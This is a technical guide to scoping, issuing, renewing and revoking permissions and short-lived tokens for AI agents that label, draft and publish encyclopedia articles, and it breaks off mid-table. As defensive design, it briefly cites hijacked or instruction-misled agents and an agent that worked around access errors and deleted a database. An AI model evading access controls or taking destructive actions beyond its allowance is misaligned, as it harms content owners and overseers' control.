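The annotator reads articles to label them and existing annotations to avoid repeating a label. It reads drafts only when its job is to check them, so the token for an ordinary labelling batch can leave out drafts. The annotator can create annotations but not write anything else, because if it could edit drafts, it could change the text it was about to approve.

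The annotator cannot update annotations, even its own. To revise a label, it adds a new one, and the publisher counts only the latest label from each identity. An update permission would let a misled annotator change Maria's "rejected" to "approved", and a delete permission would let it remove her label.

The generator can read articles to revise them and annotations to learn what needs revising, such as a missing source. It can read, create and update drafts because a revision may take several saves. It cannot delete drafts because it might discard one that an editor still wanted, so an editor clears out abandoned ones. The generator cannot write annotations because approvals are annotations, and it could then approve its own drafts. It could still change a draft after someone has approved it, so each approval has to name a particular version of the draft.

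The publisher reads the draft, its approval label and the current live article. It can publish but has no separate permission to create or update articles, so it can only copy a draft and cannot introduce text that was never in one. It also has no write access to drafts or annotations, because that would let it write and approve its own text. None of the three can delete an article. Human editors do that under their own accounts.

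### Why annotations are separate documents

An encyclopedia could instead keep each label in a field of the article. The annotator would then need permission to update articles, and on many platforms that permission also covers the text. Hygraph, a hosted content platform, cannot yet restrict access to single fields. Sanity lets developers hide a field in the editor, but its *Restrict access to specific documents* warns that anyone who can write to the document can still set that field through the API.

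When annotations are stored as separate documents, each one holds a label and a pointer to its article. A hijacked annotator can then file 200 false labels but cannot change the articles. Sitecore's *User group policies* lists two permissions designed for this split, one for creating annotations and one for creating a draft of an approved item, meant for users who may not update the item itself. These are close to what the annotator and the generator need.

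An ordinary ("strong") reference in Sanity blocks deletion of the document it points to, according to a Sanity support answer, so an editor could not delete an article until someone had removed the labels pointing to it. A "weak" reference avoids this. Labels on drafts need weak references anyway, because a published document cannot hold a strong reference to an unpublished one.

On Hygraph, linking two documents may require update permission on both. Hygraph's *Content permissions* gives the example of connecting a blog post to its author, which requires permission to update the author's document. An annotator that linked its labels to articles this way might need permission to update the articles, which the design is meant to withhold. Storing the article's ID as plain text in each label should avoid the problem.

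### The table in Sanity's roles

Sanity keeps documents in datasets, which are separate bodies of content such as "production" and "staging". Programs use accounts called robots, each with its own token. Administrators assign roles, which are named lists of permissions, to robots and people.

Custom roles require Sanity's Enterprise plan. Sanity's *Roles and permissions* lists two kinds of built-in API token, Editor (read and write) and Viewer (read only). Without a custom role, the annotator would need an Editor token and could rewrite every article.

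On the Enterprise plan, an administrator first defines permissions that each cover the documents matching a filter. The format below follows Sanity's *Build a custom role with the Access API*, without the titles and descriptions:

```
{ "name": "articles",
  "type": "sanity.document.filter",
  "config": { "filter": "_type == \"article\"" } }

{ "name": "article-drafts",
  "type": "sanity.document.filter",
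  "config": { "filter":
    "_type == \"article\" && _id in path(\"drafts.**\")" } }

{ "name": "annotations",
  "type": "sanity.document.filter",
  "config": { "filter": "_type == \"annotation\"" } }
```

The first and third filters select documents by type. The second also checks the ID, because Sanity stores drafts alongside published documents. A draft has the same type as its article, and only the `drafts.` prefix on its ID identifies it as a draft.

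The roles then list actions on those permissions:

```
{ "name": "annotator",
  "appliesToUsers": false, "appliesToRobots": true,
  "permissions": [
    { "name": "sanity-project", "action": "read" },
    { "name": "articles",       "action": "read" },
    { "name": "annotations",    "action": "read" },
    { "name": "annotations",    "action": "create" } ] }

{ "name": "generator",
  "appliesToUsers": false, "appliesToRobots": true,
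  "permissions": [
    { "name": "sanity-project", "action": "read" },
    { "name": "articles",       "action": "read" },
    { "name": "annotations",    "action": "read" },
    { "name": "article-drafts", "action": "create" },
    { "name": "article-drafts", "action": "update" } ] }
```

The `sanity-project` line gives access to basic project details, which most software needs before it can connect. The two `appliesTo` settings prevent anyone from assigning the role to a person by mistake. Read access to `articles` includes drafts, since drafts and published articles have the same type.

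The publisher needs a second kind of permission, `sanity.document.filter.mode`. Its action is always the word "mode", and the real action goes in a parameter:

```
{ "name": "articles-publish", "action": "mode",
  "params": { "mode": "publish" } }
```

Sanity's publish mode grants more than the table allows. It includes creating, updating and deleting the matching documents, so the publisher could write any text in them. This matters less for a fixed program than for a model, but it makes the publisher's token the most valuable one to steal.

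Finally, the administrator creates a robot with one of these roles:

```
{ "label": "annotator run 118",
  "expiresAt": "2026-12-07T10:00:00Z",
  "memberships": [ {
    "resourceType": "project",
    "resourceId": "PROJECT_ID",
    "roleNames": ["annotator"] } ] }
```

New Sanity API tokens never expire by default, according to *Set API token expiration in Manage* (2026). On 12 June 2026, Sanity added the optional expiry date to the settings page, with choices of 30, 60 or 90 days or a custom date. Once an administrator has set a date, they can change it but not remove it.

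Creating a robot for every run would give each batch its own identity, but Sanity emails every project administrator when someone creates a robot, so a full pass would send each administrator 200 emails. According to Sanity's *Access API reference*, these emails can be turned off only for projects less than five minutes old.

Limiting a robot to its 200 articles is harder. A filter can compare a field with a fixed value, such as `batch == 118`, but it cannot follow a reference to another document, so someone would have to write the batch number into every article and create a role for each batch. A filter can also check whether the caller's ID appears in a list stored in the document, which would let one role serve every batch. Sanity's documentation describes this for human users but is inconsistent about which of a user's two IDs the filter compares, so an administrator would have to test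 it.

### Where Sanity grants more than the role shows

The generator's role uses a permission type in which update includes delete, and Sanity states that the two cannot be granted separately. The generator can therefore delete drafts, although the word "delete" does not appear in its role. The annotator does not have this problem because it has no update permission.

Sanity's "Update and create" access level may also allow deletion. *Roles* describes three cumulative levels in the settings screen, in which "Update and create" adds editing and only "Publish" adds deletion, but Sanity's guide to custom roles warns that the mode type also covers deletion of matching documents. An administrator should attempt a deletion with "Update and create" access before relying on that level to prevent it.

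An update permission can also let the generator publish, depending on the filter. Sanity recommends using publish mode to grant that right but confirms that an update permission works too. If the generator could update everything of type "article", it could publish its own draft or skip the draft and edit the live text. Sanity's *Drafts and versions* mentions scripts that change published documents directly. A create permission with a broad filter is just as dangerous, because a new document without the `drafts.` prefix is live immediately. The `article-drafts` filter should prevent all of this, since any change to the live site involves writing to an ID without that prefix.

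Other platforms have similar surprises. On Strapi, an update request publishes its changes immediately unless the request specifies draft status.

Even with the drafts filter, the generator could overwrite or delete Maria's work. A Sanity document can have only one draft at a time, so if both are revising the Suez Canal article, they are editing the same draft. Sanity's content releases, which bundle changes for joint publication, could prevent this. A document can have a separate version in each release, with the release's name in its ID, so a filter that matched only the generator's own release would keep it from changing or deleting Maria's draft.

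Sanity's permissions can only add access, so an administrator cannot grant editing on all articles and then take it away for biographies of living people. A robot with both the generator role and the stock Editor role can edit everything, because access also adds up across roles. Someone who adds the Editor role to fix an urgent error removes every limit on what the agent can edit, even though the custom role looks the same as before. DatoCMS, by contrast, adds up the positive permissions and then subtracts a list of negative ones.

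A dataset limit applies only to the permission that contains it. Suppose the encyclopedia adds a staging dataset and gives the generator publish mode there, with `"dataset": "staging"` as a parameter. If the same role still has the plain update permission, that permission applies in every dataset, including production. Sanity advises using the mode type for every document permission in a role that needs a dataset limit. The two roles above use only the plain type, so they would apply in any dataset the project adds later.

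A narrow filter can also hide documents the agent needs. Sanity gives the example of an editor who can read articles but not the products they link to. Similarly, if articles refer to separate `source` documents, a generator that can read only articles can't open those references. It might then drop a citation or make one up, so it should also have permission to read sources.

Filters that depend on details of the user's account can grant access by mistake. Suppose a filter allows editing when an article's topic matches the topic on the editor's account. If both topics are missing, they count as equal and the editor gets access. A misspelt field name is enough to cause this. Sanity recommends adding a check that the value exists.

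### Cosmic: one write key for a whole bucket

Cosmic, another hosted platform, keeps content in buckets, each with one key for reading and one for writing. According to Spiro (2026), on Cosmic's own website, an AI client with only the read key cannot change anything, because Cosmic's servers refuse any write request whatever the model does.

Cosmic's write key covers everything in its bucket. Cosmic has no key that can create content but not delete it, and none limited to one type of content. A client with the write key can also mark its own work as published. Spiro calls draft status a "workflow convention" and says that an instruction to write only drafts works as long as the client follows it. SaaStr's code freeze relied on the same kind of instruction.

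In a single bucket, the annotator would need the write key to save a label, and could then delete all 40,000 articles. It would also share that key with the generator and the publisher. Three buckets come much closer to the permission table:

| Bucket | Annotator | Generator | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | Read key | Read key | Read and write keys |
| Drafts | Read key | Read and write keys | Read key |
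| Annotations | Read and write keys | Read key | Read key |

Each program can still delete anything in the bucket it writes to. The annotator could also alter or forge Maria's approval labels, so those belong in a fourth bucket whose write key no agent has.

Spiro recommends a simpler setup, with a read key for production and a write key only for a staging bucket or a copy. This suits a team that experiments with drafts, but an organisation that wants the agents' work to reach readers still needs a publisher to move it to production.

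### Platforms that separate editing, publishing and deleting

Hygraph can express the table almost exactly. It has seven separate actions: read, read versions, create, update, delete, publish and unpublish. An administrator grants each token its own set of these actions for each model (Hygraph's term for a type of content). A new token has no permissions, according to Hygraph's *API access*.

The generator's token can read, create and update articles, but not publish or delete them. The publisher's token can read articles and publish them from the draft stage to the live stage. It needs no update permission, so unlike Sanity's publisher it cannot write new text. Deleting a live article requires both delete and unpublish permissions, and none of the three programs has either. Unpublishing deserves the same caution as deletion because both take the article away from readers.

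Hygraph can also restrict a permission to documents that meet a condition, such as having an ID on a given list. This could limit a token to one batch, but a project environment can have at most 50 content permissions, so the administrator could not set up permissions for all 200 batches at once. Conditions also need maintenance, since renaming a field makes them invalid.

The ready-made tokens for AI assistants allow more than the table does. Hygraph's *MCP server* lists a "Content" token that can read, create, update and publish. The server offers no way to delete or unpublish, which Hygraph presents as protection against accidental data loss. But an agent that can update and publish could still replace an article with an empty page, which for readers is much the same as deleting it, so the generator should have a custom token without publish permission.

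Hygraph's *Set up the MCP server* describes a second way to connect, through a person's own login, which gives the assistant that person's permissions in every project they can reach. Some Hygraph permissions only control which buttons people see. Hygraph's *Permission combinations by job* says these do not apply to tokens, so removing a "create" button does not stop an agent using a token from creating content.

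Adobe Experience Manager, which large companies use to run websites, shows why it can be hard to let people edit content without also letting them delete it. Its standard group for everyday users, DAM Users, can add, update, delete and publish structured articles, called content fragments. Adobe's *Permission considerations for headless content* suggests creating a narrower group for people who should edit but not delete.

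The difficulty is that Adobe stores each fragment as a tree of smaller pieces, or nodes, and ordinary editing deletes some of them. Removing an alternative version of a paragraph, for example, deletes a node. Adobe's *Delete Considerations for Content Fragments* therefore sets different privileges at each level:

| Level | Privileges |
|---|---|
| The fragment or its folder | Add child nodes, modify properties |
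| The fragment's content node | The same, plus remove child nodes |
| Everything below the content node | All of these, plus remove the node itself |

An agent in this group can remove pieces inside a fragment, and could erase all of its text, but it can't delete the fragment itself. The privileges also apply to everything under the folder where the administrator sets them, so that folder should hold only content fragments.

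A later fix could undo this work. Adobe's new editor locked fragments in read-only mode for some custom user groups. *Custom user groups locked in read-only mode in new Content Fragment editor* describes a fix that grants these groups more rights, including delete and publish. An administrator applying it should check whether the agent needs those rights, since it may not use the editor at all.

| | Sanity | Cosmic | Hygraph | Adobe |
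|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access to one type of content | Yes, with a filter | No | Yes | By folder |
| Update without delete | No on the plain type; unclear on the mode type | No | Yes | Yes, for whole fragments |
| Edit drafts without publishing | Yes, with a filter on IDs | No | Yes | Yes |

### Working around a coarse platform

Moving the agents' work to a second bucket or dataset is usually the easiest workaround. On Sanity, the generator could have full editing rights in a dataset that readers never see, so deleting something there would not affect the live encyclopedia. However, the organisation then has to keep two copies of its content in sync, and the publisher has to copy between them.

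The other option is a small service between the agent and the store. The service holds the store's broad token, and the agent gets a token that works only with the service. When the generator saves a draft:

1. It sends the service an article ID and the new text.
2. The service checks the generator's token and looks up whether the article is in the current batch.
3. The service writes the request to the store itself, always to a draft and never to a live article.
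4. It sends the request with the store's token, which the generator never sees.

The service contains no code for deleting or publishing, so the generator cannot use it to do either. It can also enforce the limit of 200 articles, which is awkward on Sanity and Hygraph and impossible with Cosmic's keys. Sanity suggests a server-side check of this kind for organisations that want to allow edits but not deletions.

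Someone has to write and maintain this service. It is also a deputy in Hardy's sense, so a mistake in step 2 gives the generator access to everything. The store's log will show the service's account for every change, so the service has to record which agent requested each one. The service may not be worth the trouble for an organisation whose platform already separates update, publish and delete permissions.

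### Testing a denial

A role can grant more than it lists, so the reliable test is to attempt the forbidden action and see whether the store blocks it. Because the attempt might succeed, the administrator should run it in a separate test project that has the same roles but only documents that nobody needs.

The test account must have the agent's role and no other. If an administrator tests with their own account, the store will allow everything, so the test won't show what the agent can do. Sanity has a request that reports whether a token has a given type of permission. The check ignores limits on which documents or datasets the permission covers, so "false" is conclusive, but "true" doesn't mean the token has that permission for a particular document or dataset.

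For the generator, the most useful test is to create an article without a draft prefix:

```
POST /data/mutate/production
{ "mutations": [
  { "create": { "_type": "article", "title": "Denial test" } } ] }
```

The store should return error 403. If it accepts the request, the generator can put text on the live site. Sanity's documentation implies these results for the roles above:

| Account | Attempt | Expected result |
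|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Change an article's text | Refused |
| Annotator | Change an existing annotation | Refused |
| Generator | Edit a live article | Refused |
| Generator | Publish its own draft | Refused |
| Generator | Create an approval label | Refused |
| Generator | Delete a draft | Allowed, contrary to the table |
| Publisher | Delete an article | Allowed, contrary to the table |

A request can be refused for reasons other than the permission being tested. Every request made with an expired token fails, and a role without access to basic project details can produce misleading errors. Each test should therefore include an action that the role permits, such as saving a draft. If that also fails, the refusals don't show that the role's restrictions work. A test run too soon after a role change may also be misleading, because a change to a Sanity role usually takes effect within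 seconds but can take noticeably longer when an administrator changes many roles in quick succession.

An editor's interface is poor evidence of what an account is allowed to do. In Adobe's newer editor, the Publish button stays visible after an administrator has removed the right to publish, although Adobe's *Differences in publish permissions in AEM Content Fragment editors* confirms that the system still blocks the action. Testing through the agent is not much better. Spiro suggests connecting an AI client with a read key, asking it to create something and checking the bucket afterwards. But the bucket would also be unchanged if the model declined for reasons unrelated to the key. Sending the request directly, without a model, tests only the key.

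Administrators should repeat the tests after every change to a role. When someone deletes a custom permission in Sanity, the platform silently removes it from every role that used it. This narrows those roles, so an agent will probably stop working. An added role is more dangerous, and only the tests that attempt forbidden actions will reveal it.

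## Issuing, renewing and withdrawing short-lived tokens

If each token covers one batch and lasts a few minutes, a program has to issue a new one for every batch, without a person's help.

### One token from request to expiry

Maria starts the annotator on batch 118 at 9:00 on Monday 7 December 2026. The scheduler records that run 118 is open, that Maria started it, and which 200 articles are in the batch. The token then goes through these steps:

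1. The annotator's runtime, which is the program around the language model, proves its identity to the token service with the signed document it obtained through attestation.
2. The runtime asks for a token for run 118 and lists the actions it wants, which are reading articles and reading and creating annotations.
3. The token service checks the task. Run 118 must be open and must belong to the annotator, and Maria must have permission for the same work.
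4. The token service compares the requested actions with the annotator's permission set and keeps only those that appear in both. It adds the batch number and an expiry time ten minutes away, signs the token and logs its number.
5. The runtime attaches the token to each request it sends to the content store. The model never sees it.
6. The store verifies the signature, the expiry time and the name of the store the token is for. It then checks whether the token covers this action on this article.
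7. At 9:10 the token lapses. The store answers any later request with error 401, and the runtime has to start again from step 1.

The token contains these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.encyclopedia.example",
  "aud": "https://store.encyclopedia.example",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://encyclopedia.example/agent/annotator" },
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796634600,
  "jti": "run-118-token-1",
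  "scope": "articles:read annotations:read annotations:create",
  "run": 118,
  "batch": 118,
  "max_new_labels": 400
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the token service. The `aud` claim identifies the store, so any other system in the organisation should reject the token. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and are 600 seconds apart. The `jti` claim is the token's unique ID, which an investigator can look up in the logs.

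The encyclopedia defined the last three claims itself, so a content store will enforce them only if someone has written code to do so. Programs that read such tokens normally ignore any claim they don't recognise, so a store without code for `batch` would accept this token for all 40,000 articles. An administrator should test this by using the token to request an article from another batch, which the store should refuse with error 403. If the platform can't check the batch, the small service described earlier, between the agent and the store, can.

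The token contains the batch number instead of the 200 article IDs, because the IDs would add a few thousand characters to every request. The store therefore has to look up the batch's article list. No agent should be able to edit that list, because adding an article would give a token already in use access to more content.

### Token exchange

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defined the standard for trading one token for another, which the runtime can use in step 2. The request would look like this:

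```
POST /token
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=MARIA_LOGIN_TOKEN
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token=ANNOTATOR_IDENTITY_DOCUMENT
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience=https://store.encyclopedia.example
scope=articles:read annotations:read annotations:create
```

The subject token identifies the person the annotator is working for, and the actor token identifies the program making the request. The standard allows either delegation, where the new token identifies both Maria and the annotator, as the encyclopedia requires, or impersonation, where it identifies only Maria.

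Maria's login token should work only at the token service. If the store accepted it too, the runtime could skip the exchange and do anything Maria can do.

The standard defines the format of the request, but the narrowing in step 4 depends on the token service's own rules. Platforms differ widely in how much narrowing they support.

### Contentful: ten minutes, but every action

Contentful is a hosted content platform that customers can extend with their own programs, called apps. Contentful's *App Identity* explains that an app can run on a schedule, without a user present, and that Contentful attributes the app's changes to the app itself. The annotator and the generator could each be a separate app, so editors would see which one had changed a document.

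An app has a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key and registers the public one with Contentful. According to Contentful's *App access token*, it gets a token as follows:

1. The app writes a short statement containing its own ID, the current time and an expiry time at most ten minutes away.
2. It signs the statement with its private key and sends it to Contentful.
3. Contentful checks the signature against the public key and returns an access token.
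4. The app uses that token for up to ten minutes, and may keep it in memory until then.

The private key never leaves the app, and both the statement and the token are useless soon after anyone intercepts them.

The token works in only one environment, such as a testing copy of the site. There, it allows every action on entries (Contentful's documents), images, tags and the content types that define a document's fields. The statement has no required field for a narrower scope. An annotator that only needs to add labels would receive a token that can delete every article.

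An administrator could limit this by installing the annotator only in a separate space (body of content) that holds only annotations. The annotator would read the articles with a read-only key. This is the same workaround as the three buckets on Cosmic, and it has the same weakness, since the annotator can still delete every label in its own space.

### AWS: the overlap of two policies

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can issue much narrower credentials. A role is a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. The program sends an AssumeRole request and receives a key ID, a secret key and a session token, which together serve as its credential until they expire.

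The caller may attach a session policy, which is a second list of permissions for that session alone. The session can do only what appears in both lists:

permissions of the session = permissions of the role ∩ permissions in the session policy

AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* describes an example role that can read, write and delete every file in a storage bucket. The session policy lists only reading and writing, so the session cannot delete anything. Adding an action to the session policy that the role lacks would have no effect. An administrator can also attach a rule to the bucket that denies deletion to everyone, and an explicit denial overrides any permission.

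For the generator's run 118, the session policy for drafts might be:

```
{ "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [ {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::encyclopedia-drafts/run-118/*" } ] }
```

The generator can read and save drafts in the `run-118` folder and nowhere else in the bucket. `PutObject` also replaces an existing file of the same name, so the generator could still overwrite the drafts in that folder.

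The policy specifies a folder because a list of 200 files would not fit. AWS's *AssumeRole* limits the policy to 2,048 characters, or about ten per file, and the part of each address before the file name already takes 33. The token service could instead save the list in separate named policies and pass only their names. AWS allows up to ten of these policies per session, each with up to 6,144 characters, but the token service would have to create and delete them for every batch.

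The session policy is optional, so an agent that calls AssumeRole itself can leave the policy out and receive everything the role allows. AWS doesn't limit the session to the caller's own permissions either, because the role's permissions replace them. The token service should therefore make the call, and the agent should have no permission to do so. The token service can also name the session `run-118`, and the name will then appear in AWS's logs.

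AWS sessions last one hour by default. The caller can choose any length from 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which is at most 12 hours, but a session obtained by using one role to assume another can last no more than an hour. For agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a session policy for each task, sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, and conditions on the time of day. For example, a condition that stops allowing requests at 9:10 could cut a 15-minute session that started at 9:00 to ten minutes.

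The same guidance warns against widening an agent's permissions whenever it gets an access error. Each added permission may look harmless, but nobody removes it later, so the role eventually allows far more than any one task needs.

### Apache Polaris: credentials for one table

Apache Polaris, an open-source program, automatically writes session policies for data in the Iceberg format, which stores a large table as many files in object storage. An organisation with millions of labels might keep its annotations in this format.

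Polaris keeps a catalog of the tables and of who may use them. Apache Polaris' *Vended Credentials Reference* describes how it issues ("vends") credentials on AWS:

1. The annotator's runtime asks Polaris to load the annotations table.
2. Polaris checks what the annotator may do with that table.
3. Polaris calls AssumeRole with a session policy that lists only the table's storage locations and the permitted operations, chosen from read, list and write.
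4. Polaris passes the resulting credentials to the runtime, with their expiry time and an address for renewing them.
5. The runtime reads and writes the table's files directly in the bucket.

The annotator never has access to the rest of the bucket, and the administrator only has to maintain permissions in the catalog. Google Cloud's *Credential vending overview* describes a similar service whose tokens cover only the paths of one table and are read-only for queries that don't need to write.

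These credentials cannot be restricted to particular rows in a table. If Maria's approval labels were in the same table as the annotator's labels, the annotator could alter them, so approvals need their own table. The list of operations doesn't include deletion separately, so an administrator should test whether "write" includes it.

Credential vending also depends on the storage service. Apache Polaris' *Configuring S3 Storage* warns that some S3-compatible products have no token service. With those products, Polaris issues no credentials, and each client has to log in to the storage directly. On Azure, the credentials can last up to seven days, so an administrator should check the setting before calling them short-lived.

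### How much damage one token allows

If a thief copies a ten-minute token three minutes after it is issued, the thief has seven minutes to use it. The token lets its holder delete any of the 40,000 articles, and the store can carry out 20 deletions a second. The thief can delete 20 × 60 × 7 = 8,400 articles before the token expires.

Three limits apply to any such attack. The thief can't harm a document outside the token's scope. If the store caps the number of changes per run, the thief can't exceed the cap. And the thief can't make more calls than the store will process in the time left. The damage is therefore at most the smallest of the three:

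documents harmed ≤ min(documents in scope, cap per run, rate × time left)

At 20 deletions a second, this gives:

| Token | Documents in scope | Cap per run | Rate × time left | Most documents harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles, one hour left | 40,000 | None | 72,000 | 40,000 |
| All articles, seven minutes left | 40,000 | None | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| One batch, seven minutes left | 200 | None | 8,400 | 200 |
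| One batch with a cap, seven minutes left | 200 | 50 | 8,400 | 50 |
| One batch, five seconds left | 200 | None | 100 | 100 |

A thief working at this speed could delete the whole encyclopedia in about 33 minutes. A token with an hour left is therefore as dangerous as a permanent key if the thief acts at once. The permanent key is worse only because it would still work if a thief found it months later.

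A thief with a token limited to 200 articles can delete them all in ten seconds. Cutting the token's lifetime from an hour to ten minutes doesn't reduce the damage from such an immediate attack, but it does make a thief less likely to find a token that still works. An organisation that can improve only one of the two gets more protection against fast attacks by narrowing the scope, and against forgotten credentials by shortening the lifetime.

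A cap on changes is useful when an agent normally changes only part of its batch. If the generator usually revises about 30 of 200 articles, a cap of 50 allows its usual work. The store has to count changes across the whole run, because if the count restarted with each token, the generator could exceed the cap by renewing its token.

The bound can fail in several ways:

- **One call can change many documents.** The formula assumes one document per call. If a single call can empty a collection, the rate and the time left hardly matter, and PocketOS's database was gone nine seconds after one request. A cap fails too if it counts calls instead of documents. The scope still helps, but only if the store checks it for every document the call affects.
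- **The agent can renew its token.** A thief with a copied token has only the time left on it. A hijacked agent can keep getting new tokens, so the relevant time runs until someone stops the renewals.
- **Many agents make the same mistake.** If one hidden instruction misleads the agents on all 200 batches, each can damage 200 articles, for a total of 40,000.
- **The effect comes after expiry.** Contentful's app identities have full control over scheduled actions, such as publishing a document at a set time. An action that a thief schedules for next week might still run, even though the token expired long before.

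Agents should have no permission for bulk actions. If the platform can't separate these from ordinary edits, the service in front of the content store can block them. On Contentful, the app token also covers locales (the language versions of a site), so one call that removed a language could affect every article written in it.

### Transaction tokens

In a larger organisation, a request to save a label may pass through a gateway, a spelling checker and a search index before it reaches the store. If each program passes on the annotator's batch token, any of them could use it for other work in the batch.

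Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose replacing the batch token at the gateway with one that describes a single request. For a label on the Suez Canal article, it could contain:

```
{
  "aud": "encyclopedia.example",
  "txn": "run-118-request-37",
  "sub": "maria",
  "req_wl": "gateway.encyclopedia.example",
  "iat": 1796634120,
  "exp": 1796634180,
  "scope": "annotations.create",
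  "tctx": {
    "action": "create-label",
    "article": "suez-canal",
    "label": "needs-newer-source"
  }
}
```

The `req_wl` claim identifies the program that asked for the token, and `tctx` holds the details of the request. Each program along the way checks the signature and passes the token on unchanged. A compromised spelling checker could not change "suez-canal" to another article, because the signature would no longer match.

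The draft requires the token service to keep the new token's scope within that of the incoming token, and to refuse the request if it can't work out the incoming token's scope. A program may exchange a transaction token for a replacement only if the original hasn't expired and the replacement permits no more than the original.

A transaction token should last minutes or less, and the one above lasts 60 seconds, but the draft lets it outlive the token that the gateway exchanged for it. If the batch token expires at 9:10, a five-minute transaction token issued at 9:09 would work until 9:14. The time left in the damage bound has to include this extra time.

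A thief who copies a transaction token can send the same request again. The store can prevent this by recording each `txn` number until the token expires and rejecting any repeats. Tulshibagwale and colleagues note that this may be impractical when several copies of a program run side by side without shared memory. They also forbid programs from writing complete tokens to their logs, where someone could copy and reuse them.

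The draft is close to becoming a standard. The IETF's working group has agreed on the version of 30 July 2026, which still needs a write-up before it goes to the IETF's steering group.

### The proposed extension for agents

A basic transaction token doesn't show how many agents a request has passed through. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding the `act` claim and a new claim that records the current agent, the agent that started the chain and the number of agents so far. When the generator hands a source check to a sub-agent, the token service issues a replacement token with the count raised from 1 to 2. The encyclopedia doesn't let sub-agents start further agents, so its store could enforce that rule by refusing any token with a count above 2.

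The token can also carry an assurance level, which reflects how well the organisation has verified an agent. A chain of agents takes the level of its least trusted member, so an unverified outside agent cannot raise its level by sending its request through a trusted one. The token service must not rely on what an agent reports about itself for any field that affects access, since a hijacked agent could report anything.

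The count is accurate only if each agent requests a replacement token. If the generator passes on its own token instead, the count stays at 1, and Raut acknowledges that the record no longer matches what happened. The proposal is also much less mature than the draft it extends. It is one person's work, and the May 2026 version was due to expire on 23 November.

### Binding a token to a key

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a standard that Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) wrote, makes a copied token useless by tying it to a key that the agent's runtime keeps:

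1. The runtime creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It sends the public key with its request for a token, and the token service puts a fingerprint of that key in the token.
3. For each request to the store, the runtime signs a short new statement (a proof) that specifies the type of request, its address and the time.
4. The store checks that the key behind the signature matches the fingerprint in the token.

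A thief who finds the token in a log file can't sign the proof, so the store refuses the request even if the token has hours left. *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*, from the makers of the widely used Java toolkit Spring, describes DPoP's main purpose as stopping the use of leaked or stolen tokens.

Key binding also makes it harder for the generator to hand its token to a sub-agent, because the sub-agent would need the generator's private key too. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a 2026 draft, would apply the same protection to transaction tokens.

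The protection doesn't extend to a hijacked agent. If a hidden instruction misleads the annotator, the annotator's runtime still signs the proof, and the store receives a valid request. A thief who controls the runtime's machine can also make it sign. The store must support the standard too, because a store that checks only the token will accept a stolen copy.

AWS credentials fall between the two. A program signs each request with the secret key and doesn't send the key, so a thief can't learn it by intercepting a request. But the secret key is part of the credential that AWS issues, so anyone who copies the whole credential from a file can sign requests from another machine.

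### Renewing during a long run

If batch 118 takes 45 minutes, a ten-minute token will expire well before the end. The runtime could get a new one every eight minutes, which leaves two minutes for delays.

Many systems renew access with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program can use only to obtain new tokens. A thief could copy this secret too. The annotator doesn't need a refresh token because its runtime can prove its identity again each time it needs a new token. Tulshibagwale and colleagues ban refresh tokens for transaction tokens.

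At each renewal, the token service should check again that run 118 is open and has unfinished work. Without this check, a series of ten-minute tokens amounts to permanent access. The encyclopedia therefore gives each run an end time, such as 11:00, after which the token service issues no more tokens for it.

Maria's login can also expire while the annotator is working. The token service must then either stop the run or rely on its record that she started it. The encyclopedia's service relies on the record until the run's end time, but stops the run at the next renewal if Maria has lost her account or her permission for the work.

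Renewals put little load on the token service. If 200 agents each renew every eight minutes, they make 200 × 60 ÷ 8 = 1,500 requests an hour. AWS's token service accepts 600 requests a second by default for each account and region, which is more than two million an hour.

The timing of renewals can matter more than their total number. If the scheduler starts all 200 agents at once, they will all renew at the same moment, which could use a third of that second's AWS quota, and other programs in the account share that quota. Giving each agent a small random delay spreads the requests out.

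An outage of the token service is a greater concern. Because agents renew their tokens at eight minutes, each token has between two and ten minutes left at any time. An outage shorter than two minutes won't interrupt any agent, but after ten minutes all of them will have stopped. One-hour tokens renewed at 48 minutes would leave at least 12 minutes to restore the service before any agent stopped, but would also give a thief more time to use a stolen token.

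### When a token expires in the middle of a write

A store normally checks the token when a request arrives, so a single save that begins before the token expires at 9:10 should finish. A change that takes several requests can fail partway. If the generator saves the new text of an article at 9:09:59 and its list of sources at 9:10:01, the store accepts the text but rejects the sources, leaving a draft whose citations don't match.

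The runtime can prevent most such cases by checking the token's remaining time before it starts a change, and renewing the token first if too little is left. If the store can apply several edits so that either all succeed or none do, the generator should send the text and the sources together.

When the runtime gets error 401, it should fetch a new token and repeat the refused request. Repeating is less safe when the connection fails before any answer arrives, because the store may already have saved the change and a second attempt could create a duplicate label. The annotator can avoid this by giving each label a fixed ID made from the run, the article and the type of label. If the first attempt succeeded, the store will reject the second because the ID already exists.

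The runtime should handle issuing, renewing and withdrawing tokens without involving the model. A model that receives an "access denied" error may try to work around it, as PocketOS's agent did.

### Withdrawing a token before it expires

At 9:03 an editor notices that run 118 is producing false labels. An administrator can tell the token service to stop issuing tokens for the run, but the current token will keep working until 9:10 because the store reads the permissions from the token itself.

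The store can use token introspection, another OAuth standard, to check with the token service whether a token is still active. If it checks before every request, a withdrawal takes effect at once, but every request takes longer and the store stops working whenever the token service does. Caching each result for 30 seconds makes these checks far less frequent, but a thief making 20 deletions a second could still make 600 before the next check.

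Alternatively, the token service can send the store a list of withdrawn token numbers. With ten-minute tokens the list stays short, because the store can drop each number once its token expires.

AWS uses a different method. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke credentials after it has issued them. But AWS checks the permissions behind them at every request, so an administrator can make the credentials useless by changing the role. There are two ways to do this:

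| Method | Who loses access | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deny one session by its name | Run 118 only | It may take a few minutes |
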